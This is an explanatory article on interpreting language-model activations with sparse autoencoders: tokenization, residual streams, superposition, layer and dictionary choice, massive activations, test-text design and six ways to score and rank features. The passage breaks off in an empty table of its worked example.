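# Finding which learned features respond to a token, and how far top activations can be trusted

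## Tokens, activations and learned features

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. The network turns each piece into a long list of numbers, which successive layers transform to produce a prediction. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies what those numbers represent and how the network computes with them. A common exercise is to pick a word in a text, find the learned "features" that respond most strongly to it, and say what each one stands for. Finding the features takes only a few matrix multiplications, but interpreting them is much harder, and a strong response is weaker evidence of what a feature stands for than it appears to be.

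### From a token to a vector

A token is the unit of text that a model reads, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Token boundaries depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits the text, and can fall in unexpected places. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is a single token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" without one. Anyone looking for the features that respond to a word therefore has to check first how many tokens the word is.

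Most current language models are transformers. A transformer looks up a starting vector for each token, the embedding, and sends it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and neither replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write layer ℓ as

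h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

where h(0) is the embedding. The running vector h is the residual stream. At any layer it equals the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added, and it has hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

The MLP works on each token position separately, while attention moves information between positions. Elhage and colleagues describe an attention head as reading from the residual stream of one token and writing to that of another. In models that generate text from left to right, a position can use information only from itself and the positions before it. A model with no layers can use only the current token, because it goes straight from the token's embedding to a prediction.

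From the first attention layer onwards, the vector at a token also carries some information about the preceding context. The token "bank" starts with the same embedding in "river bank" and "investment bank", apart from any position information the model adds, but the two vectors can differ after one attention layer. "The features of a token" is therefore shorthand for the features of the vector at one position in one text, and a feature that fires strongly there may be responding to something several words earlier.

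### Neurons, directions and superposition

A neuron is one of the hidden units of an MLP. Some neurons have a clear subject, but many are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that no short label fits, because it responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

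The architecture gives no reason to expect an individual entry of the residual stream to be more meaningful than any other direction, where a direction is a vector in the space of activations. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Projecting an activation vector onto a direction, by taking the dot product, gives a score. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to such a direction, and the score approximates how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation in some settings and list counterexamples.

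The usual explanation for why neurons respond to a mix of subjects is superposition, the hypothesis that a model encodes many more features than its vectors have dimensions. A space of d dimensions can hold only d directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. If only a few concepts are present at any one time, the slight overlap between their directions causes little interference. Under this scheme, each neuron helps encode many concepts.

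Superposition remains unproven in large models, and polysemantic neurons are not proof of it. Bricken and colleagues give a small counterexample, in which a model has one neuron that is either on or off. Its inputs are four equally common concepts, A to D, which never occur together and each of which predicts its own next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability equally among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though it carries no superposed directions. Barez and colleagues add that the methods described next can recover interpretable features even where there is no superposition,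 so the methods' success does not confirm the hypothesis either.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activation vectors of the first. It tries to rebuild each vector from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. In the form that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, with lighter notation, the encoder and the decoder are

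fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + … + fₘ(x) dₘ

Here x is the activation vector, m is the number of features, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The encoder row eᵢ is the direction that feature i detects, so its dot product with x is large when x points that way. A negative encoder bias bᵢ sets how large the dot product must be before the feature fires. The decoder column dᵢ is the direction that the feature adds to the rebuilt vector x̂, in proportion to fᵢ(x), and it can differ from eᵢ. The decoder bias c is the same starting point for every token.

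Training adjusts all of these weights to minimise, on average over a large corpus,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₘ(x))

The squared error penalises poor reconstruction, and the sum of activations, weighted by λ, penalises the use of many features. A count of active features would express the aim more directly, but it gives training no gradient to follow. Penalising the sum shrinks activations even where a feature plainly applies. Training can also lower the penalty just by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder columns to compensate. Some designs prevent this by fixing every column at length one. Templeton and colleagues instead multiply each fᵢ(x) by the length of its column, both in the penalty and when they report activations.

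This objective rewards accurate reconstruction from few active features and does not mention concepts, so it is an empirical finding that so many dictionary entries look meaningful. Barez and colleagues keep the word "feature" for a structure that both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on its expression, while most SAE papers call every dictionary entry a feature, whether or not it has been shown to do either. In this more common sense, whether a feature matches a human concept is an open question in each case. "Activation" is ambiguous too. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, an illustrated introduction by Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025), uses it for the output of a whole layer, while the activation of a feature is the single number fᵢ(x) at one token position. The feature fires when that number is above zero.

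In a simple two-dimensional example, the activation is (3, 1) and the dictionary has three features, one more than the number of dimensions.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder row | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Dot product with (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Encoder bias | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 |
| Sum | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| After ReLU | 2.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| After TopK with k = 1 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
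| After JumpReLU with threshold 1 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

After ReLU, the three feature values are 2.5, 0 and 0.6. Feature 3's row overlaps with the other two, so its dot product is close to feature 1's, even though the activation lies about 18 degrees from feature 1's direction and 35 degrees from feature 3's. The bias is meant to reduce responses caused by this kind of overlap, and here its value of −2 removes most of feature 3's dot product.

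The last two lines of the table replace ReLU with other activation functions. TopK keeps the k largest sums on each token and sets the rest to zero, so whether feature 3 fires depends on the other features' sums as well as its own, which can make the cutoff unstable. JumpReLU keeps any sum above a threshold learned separately for each feature. With k = 1, or with a threshold of 1, only feature 1 fires. Dropping feature 3 increases the reconstruction error. If the decoder columns equal the encoder rows and c is zero, features 1 and 3 together rebuild the activation as (2.86, 0.48), with a squared error of 0.29. Feature 1 alone gives (2.5, 0), with a squared error of 1.25.

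*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to the whole batch instead of to each token. BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest values across n tokens, so one token may keep many features and another almost none. After training, a single threshold estimated from many batches replaces the batch comparison. In one such dictionary, Bussmann and colleagues counted one active feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others, with a cluster of low counts at the marker that opens a text. Because the same activation vector can give a longer or shorter list of features under different activation functions, reporting that a feature did not fire means little without the function and its setting.

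Real dictionaries are far larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Anthropic's production model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features fired on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. Up to 35% of the variance is therefore unexplained, and ranking the features on a token cannot show what that remainder contains.

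### Which features fire on this token, and which inputs fire this feature

Feature activations over a large corpus can be arranged in a table with a row for every token position and a column for every feature. Each cell holds the feature's activation at that position, and almost every cell is zero. The features that fire on a chosen token can be read along one row, which takes a single run of the model on a single text. Finding the inputs that activate a chosen feature means reading down a column, which requires running the model over the whole corpus. Even a large corpus is only a sample of the text that the model could be given.

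Two statistics describe how full the table is. L0 is the average number of features that fire on one token. Density is the share of tokens in a corpus on which a given feature fires; *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also lists it as latent firing frequency. The densities of all the features add up to L0, since both are computed from the same nonzero cells. For the 34-million-feature dictionary, an L0 below 300 implies an average density below nine tokens in a million. Densities vary widely around that average, and roughly 65% of those features did not fire once in a sample of ten million tokens.

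Most analyses of a token first find the features that are active on it, then look at where else some of those features activate. To find out whether their dictionaries had a feature for a given concept, Templeton and colleagues ran a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" through the model and took the five features with the highest activation on the final token. They then had a language model describe what each feature fires on across other texts, and a human rater judged whether the description singled out the concept. The usual way to study where a feature activates, which Shu and colleagues call MaxAct, is to search a large corpus for its top-activating examples, the passages on which its activation is highest.

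Knowing which features respond to a token does not establish what else those features respond to. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a short Python function containing a variable misspelt as "rihgt", and one feature fired almost continuously from the misspelling on. The feature also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme, and on division by zero and invalid input to a function, where nothing is misspelt. It stayed at zero on typos in English prose. Templeton and colleagues settled on the label "errors in code", although the first example alone would also have fit "typo detector". They added that they had not shown the feature to cover every kind of code error.

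Their caveat concerns sensitivity, which is how often a feature fires when the proposed concept is present. Specificity is how often the concept is present when the feature fires. A label can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a feature that fired only on one particular bug would be perfectly specific to code errors but almost useless for finding them.

Bricken and colleagues measured specificity for a feature that responds to Arabic script, which a program can recognise from its character codes. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. That share was 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% where its activation exceeded 5. Someone who looked only at the strongest examples would have missed that about a fifth of all firings were on something else. The model had a single layer, and Bricken and colleagues say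 they picked features that would be easy to analyse, so these numbers should not be treated as typical of features in a large model.

The same feature also had gaps. In a random sample, it failed to fire on five instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", and a different Arabic-script feature fired on each of them. Where the tokenizer had split one character into several tokens, the feature typically fired only on the last. Activating examples can show such gaps when the feature fires on neighbouring tokens in the same passage. But they exclude texts on which the feature never fires, so they can't show a gap that covers whole texts. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) raises this problem in general and defines sensitivity without using a label, as the probability that a feature fires on texts similar to its activating examples. The paper avoids labels because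 when a feature doesn't fire on a text that fits its label, the feature may have a gap or the label may be too broad, and it is hard to tell which from a test based on the label.

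## Choosing the layer, the dictionary and the test text

A list of top features applies only to one token in one text, for one dictionary at one layer. Changing any of these can change the list, so an analyst should choose them and record the reasons before ranking features.

### Layer and site

The residual stream starts as the token's embedding and ends as the basis for predicting the next token. Early layers therefore mostly carry the word's identity, while later layers carry more about its context and what is likely to follow. A feature that fires on "bank" in a late layer may have more to do with "account" as a likely next word than with banks. A middle layer, like the one Templeton and colleagues used, is a reasonable starting point for studying what a word means in context.

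There is little direct evidence on this. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on each layer of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI, and compared the strongest feature on a word across sentences that use the word in different senses. From about the sixth layer on, different senses more often had different strongest features. But a dictionary whose features fired at random would also give a different strongest feature nearly every time, so this result alone doesn't establish that deeper layers separate senses better.

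A dictionary can decompose either the residual stream or the update that one layer's attention or MLP adds to it. If layer 3 writes a concept into the stream and layer 10's MLP adds nothing to it, a dictionary for that MLP's output will not show the concept, even though it is still available to the model. A dictionary for the attention output mainly shows what the layer brought in from the preceding text. When Minegishi and colleagues trained dictionaries on all three sites in GPT-2 small's fourth layer, the attention output was the most likely to give different strongest features for different senses of a word, but it was also less consistent when the sense stayed the same. The residual stream is the natural default for finding what is present at a token, while the other two sites are more useful for finding how it got there.

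### Width, L0 and training recipe

The width of a dictionary is the number of features in it. Minegishi and colleagues varied the width on GPT-2 small's fourth layer from 8 to 128 times the length of the activation vector, which has 768 entries. They scored each dictionary on pairs of uses of the same word. A pair counted as correct if the two uses had the same sense and the same strongest feature, or different senses and different strongest features. Guessing would score 50%. The score rose from 60% at the smallest width to 67% at 64 times, then fell to 66%. Extra width helps up to a point, but it may also split one broad feature into several narrow ones, which makes the list of features for a token longer and more specific.

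L0 is harder to choose. Researchers have mostly treated the choice as a trade-off between sparsity and accurate reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that a low L0 also makes the features wrong. They first tested this on artificial activations built from five known, orthogonal concepts. Each concept was present 40% of the time, so two were present on average. One concept tended to occur with each of the other four. A dictionary with an L0 of 2 recovered all five concepts. With an L0 of 1.8, training moved away from the correct solution even when it started there, and the dictionary columns for the other four concepts each came to include a component of the first. When they made the correlations negative, that component was negative.

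An example shows why training favours this. Suppose concepts A and B have directions at right angles and a strength of 1 when present. Suppose also that A is present on 60% of the tokens where B is, and that the limit on active features leaves no room on those tokens for A's own feature. If B's column contains only B's direction, leaving out A gives an average squared error of 0.6 across the tokens where B is present. If the column also contains 0.6 of A's direction, the error falls to 0.24, because including part of A reduces the error when A is present by more than it increases the error when A is absent.

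In a larger artificial case with 50 concepts, 11 of them present on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an L0 of 5 corrupted every feature, while an L0 of 18 still left many correct. At an L0 of 5, the trained dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, against 4.88 for a dictionary containing the true concepts, so better reconstruction at the same L0 does not guarantee better features. Someone studying a token could be misled by a feature that fires on it only because the token's concept often accompanies the one the feature mainly represents.

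Nobody knows the true number of concepts on a token in a real model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used an indirect measure. They subtracted the decoder bias from each activation, projected the result onto every decoder column, sorted the projections from largest to smallest, and checked their size just under halfway down the list. Most concepts are absent from any given token, so projections at that point should be near zero if the columns are clean and larger if they are mixed. In layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1b, two small open models, the measure rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, the best range was about 200 to 250. Dictionaries with an L0 near these values also did best at sparse probing, where a simple classifier detects a labelled concept from a few features. Most of the open dictionaries they surveyed have an L0 below 100.

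These figures come from three layers of two small models, with dictionaries of one width. Even a single layer may not have one correct L0, because at an L0 of 750 some features seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed. A low L0 is a reason to repeat the analysis with a denser dictionary, and to be wary of features that appear only in the sparser one.

The training recipe also matters, but the evidence on activation functions is hard to apply. On the fourth layer of GPT-2 small, Minegishi and colleagues got the best F1 score, 0.76, from plain ReLU, compared with 0.67 for the best JumpReLU variant and at most 0.66 for TopK. However, their ReLU dictionary had 531 active features per token and the JumpReLU ones more than 700, for an activation vector with only 768 entries. Public dictionaries are far sparser, so the ranking could be different for them.

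### Public dictionaries

Training a dictionary takes a lot of compute, so most analysts will use a public one and choose among the layers and sites it covers. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the main suites, all of which include every layer of their models.

| Suite | Models | Sites | Activation function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 family | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output | JumpReLU |
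| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 family | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output | JumpReLU |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output | TopK |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families | Residual stream | TopK |

The first three also include transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input through sparse features. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google's model card for one of them, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, lists a variety of widths and L0 values at four layers and a smaller range at all the others, so those four layers are the best place to check whether a result holds in a different dictionary. The original Gemma Scope is still available for Gemma 2.

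*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers seven models, with 32,000 to 128,000 features per dictionary and an L0 of 50 or 100. Both L0 values are well below the range that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found best for Gemma-2-2b, though they did not test Qwen models. All the dictionaries except those for Qwen3.5-27B come from base models, which have not had instruction training. Someone studying a Qwen3 chat model could instead use the dictionaries that *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* introduces for the instruction-tuned versions.

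The website Neuronpedia hosts all four suites in the table, along with dictionaries for other models such as Gemma 4, Olmo 3 and gpt-oss. *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* (Lin, 2025) introduced the site's token search, which shows the strongest features on each token of any text the user enters. The search covers one dictionary at a time, and feature numbers do not carry over between dictionaries, so feature 6159 at one layer has no special connection to feature 6159 at the next.

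### How the tokenizer splits the word

A word can correspond to several tokens. Many tokenizers attach the preceding space to a word, so "bank" at the start of a text and "bank" in the middle of a sentence are separate vocabulary entries, each with its own embedding. "Bank", "banks" and "BANK" may also be separate entries, or may be split into pieces. Someone who enters a word without the preceding space may test a form that rarely occurs in ordinary text.

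The remedy is to run every form of the word, inside a sentence, through the model's tokenizer and record the token IDs. Each form then needs its own set of contexts until the results show that the forms share their main features. Pooling the contexts from the start could hide a feature that fires only on capitalised words or only on plurals.

If the tokenizer splits the word, the last piece is usually the best position to read, because it is the first position where the model has seen the whole word. The Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues studied usually activated on the last piece of split characters. The last piece may also activate features for its own spelling, such as a plural ending, and testing other words with the same ending helps to identify these features. Minegishi and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping only words that are a single token in GPT-2 small. Their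 results therefore do not cover split words, and another model's tokenizer may split the words they kept.

### The first position and other outliers

The first position in a text needs separate treatment because a few entries in its activation vector can reach thousands of times the median size. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) notes that these massive activations occur in the same few dimensions across inputs and at just a few positions, most often the start of the sequence or a delimiter. They are closely linked to attention sinks, which *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) defines as tokens with little meaning, usually the first token, that receive a disproportionate share of the attention from later tokens.

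This happens because the first position can attend only to itself. The attention weights at a position add up to one, so its single weight is always one, and its attention output is a fixed linear function of its own input alone. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), this steers the vector towards a direction that a later MLP amplifies enormously. In nearly all the models tested, the effect occurs whichever token comes first. A delimiter can behave the same way if early attention heads make it attend mostly to itself.

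Many tokenizers place a special beginning-of-sequence token at the start, and the spike then falls on that token. If the tokenizer doesn't add one, the spike falls on the first word of the test text, and the strongest features there may reflect the word's position rather than the word itself. A feature's activation depends on a dot product, so the length of the vector is enough to cause this. On a vector 100 times the usual length, an encoder row with a cosine of 0.05 to the vector gets a dot product five times as large as a perfectly aligned row gets on an ordinary token.

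Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how massive activations affect dictionaries in ten models. In the middle layers, the first principal component accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance of the activations. In TopK dictionaries with 64 active features, trained on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the features active on a token with massive activations were at least slightly aligned with that component. Features with intermediate alignment almost never had a counterpart in a second dictionary that started from different random weights, so a ranking of features on such a token mostly reflects chance in training.

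The first position should therefore stay in the input, because other tokens attend to it, but be left out of the rankings, averages and top-activating examples. Neuronpedia's token search has an option to exclude it because, as Lin notes, its activations can hide other results. In Llama-3.1-8B, dropping the first position cut the dominant direction's share of variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share was still 99.7% after dropping it, which implies that outliers occur at other positions too. Likely places include newlines, periods, commas and function words such as "the" and "of", which *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) lists among the attention sinks in the models it examines.

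A more general filter computes the length of every activation vector and drops positions where it exceeds some multiple of the median. Delisle and Tan tried 5, 10 and 20 times the median for Qwen-Scope, and each cutoff removed only about 0.8% of activations at the early and middle layers they tested. If the chosen token is a comma or "the", the filter may remove some of the positions under study, so researchers should report how many it removes.

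Outliers also distort a dictionary's reported quality figures. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Among public suites, the unexplained share of variance outside that direction was close to the overall unexplained share for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, about twice as high for Gemma Scope 2, and about 99 times as high for Qwen-Scope. Removing the outliers nearly eliminated the gap for Qwen-Scope.

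The Qwen Team filtered out extremely long vectors during training, many of them from the first token of a text. This stabilises training, but the dictionary does not learn to reconstruct such vectors. When Delisle and Tan trained a GPT-2 dictionary with a similar filter and tested it on all tokens, its squared error was 3.5 times the total variance, which is worse than always predicting the average activation. The first-token features of a dictionary trained this way have no useful interpretation.

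### One context or many

The simplest test text is the token alone, after a beginning-of-sequence token if the model uses one. This tests every word the same way and takes very little compute, so it suits a scan of the whole vocabulary. But the model has no context to tell which sense of "bank" is meant, and real text rarely contains a word in isolation.

A fixed template, such as "The next word is" followed by the token, makes different words comparable because the text before them is identical. It also brings in features that respond to the template. Running many unrelated words through the template exposes these features, because they fire for all of the words. Even after removing them, the analyst knows only how the model represents the word in one rather odd sentence.

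Natural contexts, sampled from a corpus, show how the model represents the word in ordinary use. But a feature that activates on the token may be responding to the surrounding topic rather than to the word. A random sample may also contain very few examples of a rare sense.

Minegishi and colleagues provide the best evidence on how misleading a single context can be. Their benchmark, PS-Eval, has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a target word, half using it in the same sense and half in different senses. For the word "space", one different-sense pair describes astronauts walking in outer space and the space between someone's teeth. A same-sense pair describes the space between the teeth and an open space in the jungle. The researchers put each sentence and its target word into a fixed format, recorded the strongest feature on the target word, and checked whether it was the same for both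 sentences in a pair. The results for three public dictionaries follow.

| Model | Same strongest feature when the sense is the same | Same strongest feature when the sense differs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 62% |
| Pythia 70M | 72% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2b | 74% | 70% |

Ideally the first column would be close to 100% and the second close to zero. For Gemma-2-2b, whose dictionary came from Gemma Scope, the two are almost equal, so a shared strongest feature is almost no evidence that two uses of a word share a sense. The strongest feature also differed in about a quarter of the same-sense pairs, and an analyst who had seen only one of the two sentences would have had no sign of this.

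The benchmark shows that the top feature from one sentence is an unreliable guide to the word. The table can't be used to rank the models, since the dictionaries come from different layers. Nor does it prove that the dictionaries lack features for individual senses. As Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge, the strongest feature may reflect something other than the word's meaning, and a feature for the sense could be second or tenth on the list. In some pairs, even the strongest feature separated the senses. For "space", the feature from the astronaut sentence pointed towards output words such as "flight" and "gravity", and the one from the teeth sentence towards "Layout" and "vacated".

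### A default design

A sound default starts from a residual-stream dictionary at a middle layer, with a second dictionary of higher L0 or different width at the same layer as a check. The test texts cover each main sense of the word, and each sense has a matched set in which another word takes the token's place. For "bank", with the position to read at the end of each example, the sets could look like this:

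| Set | Example | Contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Money sense | "She paid the cheque in at the bank" | 100 |
| Money sense, token replaced | "She paid the cheque in at the branch" | 100 |
| River sense | "They tied the boat up at the bank" | 100 |
| River sense, token replaced | "They tied the boat up at the jetty" | 100 |

The words that show which sense of the token is meant have to come before it. In the PS-Eval sentence "The ball rolled into the corner pocket", they come after "ball", so they can't affect the vector at that token. The token should also be well past the first position and have the same capitalisation and leading space in every test sentence.

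The replaced sets separate the token's effect from that of its surroundings. Because the text to the left is identical, any difference between the two vectors at that position comes from the token itself. A feature that fires as strongly on "branch" as on "bank" is responding to something the two sentences share, such as the topic of money. The Qwen Team describe a similar way to find features for steering, which is to compare examples that have a property with examples that lack it and look for the features whose average activation differs most. Any replacement word also activates features of its own, so the replaced sets should use several different words.

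A hundred contexts per set is a compromise. If a feature fires on half of all uses in a given sense, 100 independent contexts estimate that share to within about 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, and 25 contexts only to within about 20. The contexts should come from different documents, because ten sentences from one article about a bank robbery are close to a single observation. It also helps to choose features using one half of each set and check that they show the same difference on the other half, because with tens of thousands of features to compare, some will differ between the sets by chance.

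## Scoring and ranking the features that fire on a token

With a dictionary and test texts in hand, getting to a ranked list of features takes six steps:

1. Run the text through the model and save the activation vector x at the token's position, at the dictionary's layer and site.
2. Encode x, which gives an activation fᵢ(x) for every feature i.
3. List the features that fire.
4. Give each of them a score.
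5. Filter out features that would clutter the list, such as those that fire on nearly every token.
6. Sort the rest by score.

The first three steps are mechanical, but some dictionaries require rescaled activations. Templeton and colleagues, for example, multiplied all activation vectors by a constant so that their average squared length equalled the number of entries in each vector. An analyst who skips the rescaling may get the wrong features without seeing an error message.

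The last three steps involve judgement, and they matter because most people read only the top of the list. With an L0 of 100, about 100 features fire on a typical token, and different scoring methods can put quite different features in the first ten.

### Neuronpedia's two searches

Neuronpedia's older search takes a whole text. By default, it ranks features by their highest activation on any token, according to Neuronpedia's documentation. If the user selects particular tokens, it ranks features by the sum of their activations on those tokens. In the documentation's example, the text is a sentence about the novel *Great Expectations* and the user selects the title. The first result is a feature that activates on "Great", so a feature can apparently top the list by responding to one word of a phrase.

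The whole-text search covers every layer in a set of dictionaries unless the user picks specific layers. Each layer has its own dictionary, and an activation of 20 may not mean the same at layer 2 as at layer 10, so searching one layer at a time is safer.

In the newer token search, which Lin introduced in April 2025, hovering over a token shows its top features. The search can exclude the first position and hide features whose density is above a threshold. Users can sort the combined list for the text by frequency, maximum activation or density. Frequency, the default, is the number of tokens in the entered text on which a feature fires, while density is how often it fires across a whole corpus. In Lin's demonstration with a text about Magna Carta, the top feature fired on 14 tokens and had a label about historical references. That label is a fair summary of the text but gives little information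 about any one token, so the hover list is more useful than the default order for studying a single token.

The density threshold can also hide the feature someone is looking for. Lin wanted a general feature for words that start with "z", and raised the threshold because such a feature should be active in more texts than one for "zebra". The search then returned a candidate, which fired on all 427 z-words from a Scrabble list.

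### Six scores

Let μᵢ be feature i's mean activation over all tokens in a corpus, including those where it is zero, and let Mᵢ be its maximum activation. The main scores are as follows.

| Score | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activation | fᵢ(x) | Strength of the response, in the feature's own units |
| Activation times decoder norm | fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖ | Length of the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction |
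| Activation minus corpus mean | fᵢ(x) − μᵢ | How far the feature is above its usual level |
| Fraction of corpus maximum | fᵢ(x) / Mᵢ | How close the response is to the strongest in the corpus |
| Difference | mean of fᵢ with the token − mean of fᵢ without it | How much of the response depends on the token |
| Activation times gradient | fᵢ(x) (dᵢ · ∇m) | Estimated effect on a chosen output m |

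**Raw activation and decoder norm.** Raw activation is the usual score, but its scale is arbitrary. In a ReLU dictionary, doubling a feature's encoder row and bias while halving its decoder column doubles its activation but leaves the reconstructions unchanged. Multiplying the activation by the decoder norm (the length of the decoder column) cancels the change. The two scores are identical when every decoder column has length one.

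Encoder rows also differ in length, which affects how features rank on a token. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that in TopK dictionaries for the model Qwen3-8B, a few features with long rows filled the available places on most tokens, while about 92% of features were dead. A feature that ranks near the top for many unrelated tokens may do so because its row is long. The length of x multiplies every feature's dot product on a token equally, so apart from the biases it doesn't affect their order, but it does affect comparisons of one feature's activation on different tokens.

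**Subtracting the mean.** The decoder is linear, so the difference between a token's reconstruction and the average reconstruction is

x̂ − average x̂ = (f₁(x) − μ₁) d₁ + … + (fₘ(x) − μₘ) dₘ

Each term is one feature's contribution to the difference between this token and the average token. The sum includes features that do not fire. If a feature with a mean activation of 38 does not fire on the token, it contributes −38 times its decoder column. Its absence may be what most distinguishes the token, but a list of firing features omits it.

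Researchers who study robot-control models face a similar problem. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) distinguishes features that are highly active around an event from features whose activation changes at the event, and subtracts the average over the surrounding window before scoring the change. It also includes a random selection of live features in the comparison, because a ranking that does no better than chance isn't useful. For tokens, an analyst can similarly examine a few randomly chosen firing features along with the top ten.

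**Dividing by the feature's maximum activation** puts features on a common scale, but each score then depends on one extreme passage. The maximum can only rise as the corpus grows, so fractions from different corpora are not comparable. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) object to binning activations by their fraction of the maximum when testing feature explanations, because one outlier can push activations of meaningfully different size into the same bin. They use quantiles of each feature's own activations instead. The equivalent for ranking is to score an activation by its percentile among the feature's nonzero activations in the corpus.

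The **difference score** uses the matched sets from the default design, such as those with "branch" in place of "bank". It is the only one of the six scores that separates the token from its surroundings. Goodfire, an interpretability company, documents a function of this kind that takes two sets of conversations and returns the features that point towards each set.

A plain difference has the same problem with units as raw activation. Cohen's d avoids this by dividing the difference by the typical spread of activations within each set. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) ranks features this way, using 1,000 texts that contain reasoning and 1,000 that do not. A candidate feature must have a d of at least 0.3, a p-value of at most 0.01 after correction for the number of comparisons, and an AUC of at least 0.6. The AUC is the probability that the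 feature is more active on a random text with reasoning than on a random text without it, with ties counting as half.

A minimum AUC can exclude a perfectly reliable feature for a rare sense of a word. Suppose a feature fires on a share p of the contexts with the token and on none of the contexts without it. Its AUC is p + (1 − p)/2, or 0.5 + p/2, so a minimum of 0.6 excludes every such feature that fires on fewer than 20% of the contexts with the token. Scoring each sense separately avoids this.

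*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes a search for features that distinguish one pool of texts from two others, which requires two contrasts. The score standardises each contrast across all features, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and then averages the two. Standardising would not change the order of a single contrast, but here it stops the contrast with the larger numbers from dominating the average. The feature with the largest raw difference did not come first in the combined ranking. The paper also reports resampling the data 500 times and recording how often each feature reached the top 50. This check takes little compute and shows which entries depend on a handful of contexts.

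**Activation times gradient.** Of the six scores, only this one depends on whether the model uses the feature. The analyst chooses a number m that the model computes later, such as the logit of "account" (the model's score for that word as the next token, before it converts scores into probabilities). The gradient ∇m gives the rate at which m changes as x moves in each direction. Removing feature i subtracts fᵢ(x) dᵢ from x, so m falls by approximately fᵢ(x) (dᵢ · ∇m), which is the feature's score. A negative score means that the feature lowers m.

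Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *circuit-tracer*, a paper on a software library for tracing how features produce an output, that not all active features are causally relevant to what the model does. Ablating each active feature in turn, by setting it to zero, would measure its effect but takes one run of the model per feature. Gradient methods are faster but give lower-quality estimates, because the model is not linear and the slope may change between x and zero. Gradients are therefore best for choosing a short list of features to check by ablation. The scores also depend heavily on the choice of m. A feature that marks "bank" as a financial institution could score highly if m is based on "account" and close to zero if m is based on "the".

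### A worked example

Consider three invented features that fire on the same token.

| | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation on the token | 40 | 22 | 15 |
| Corpus mean | 38 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Corpus maximum | 60 | 24 | 75 |
| Density | 0.95 | 0.0005 | 0.02 |
| Decoder norm | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Four of the scores follow from these numbers alone, and each gives a different order.

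| Score | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
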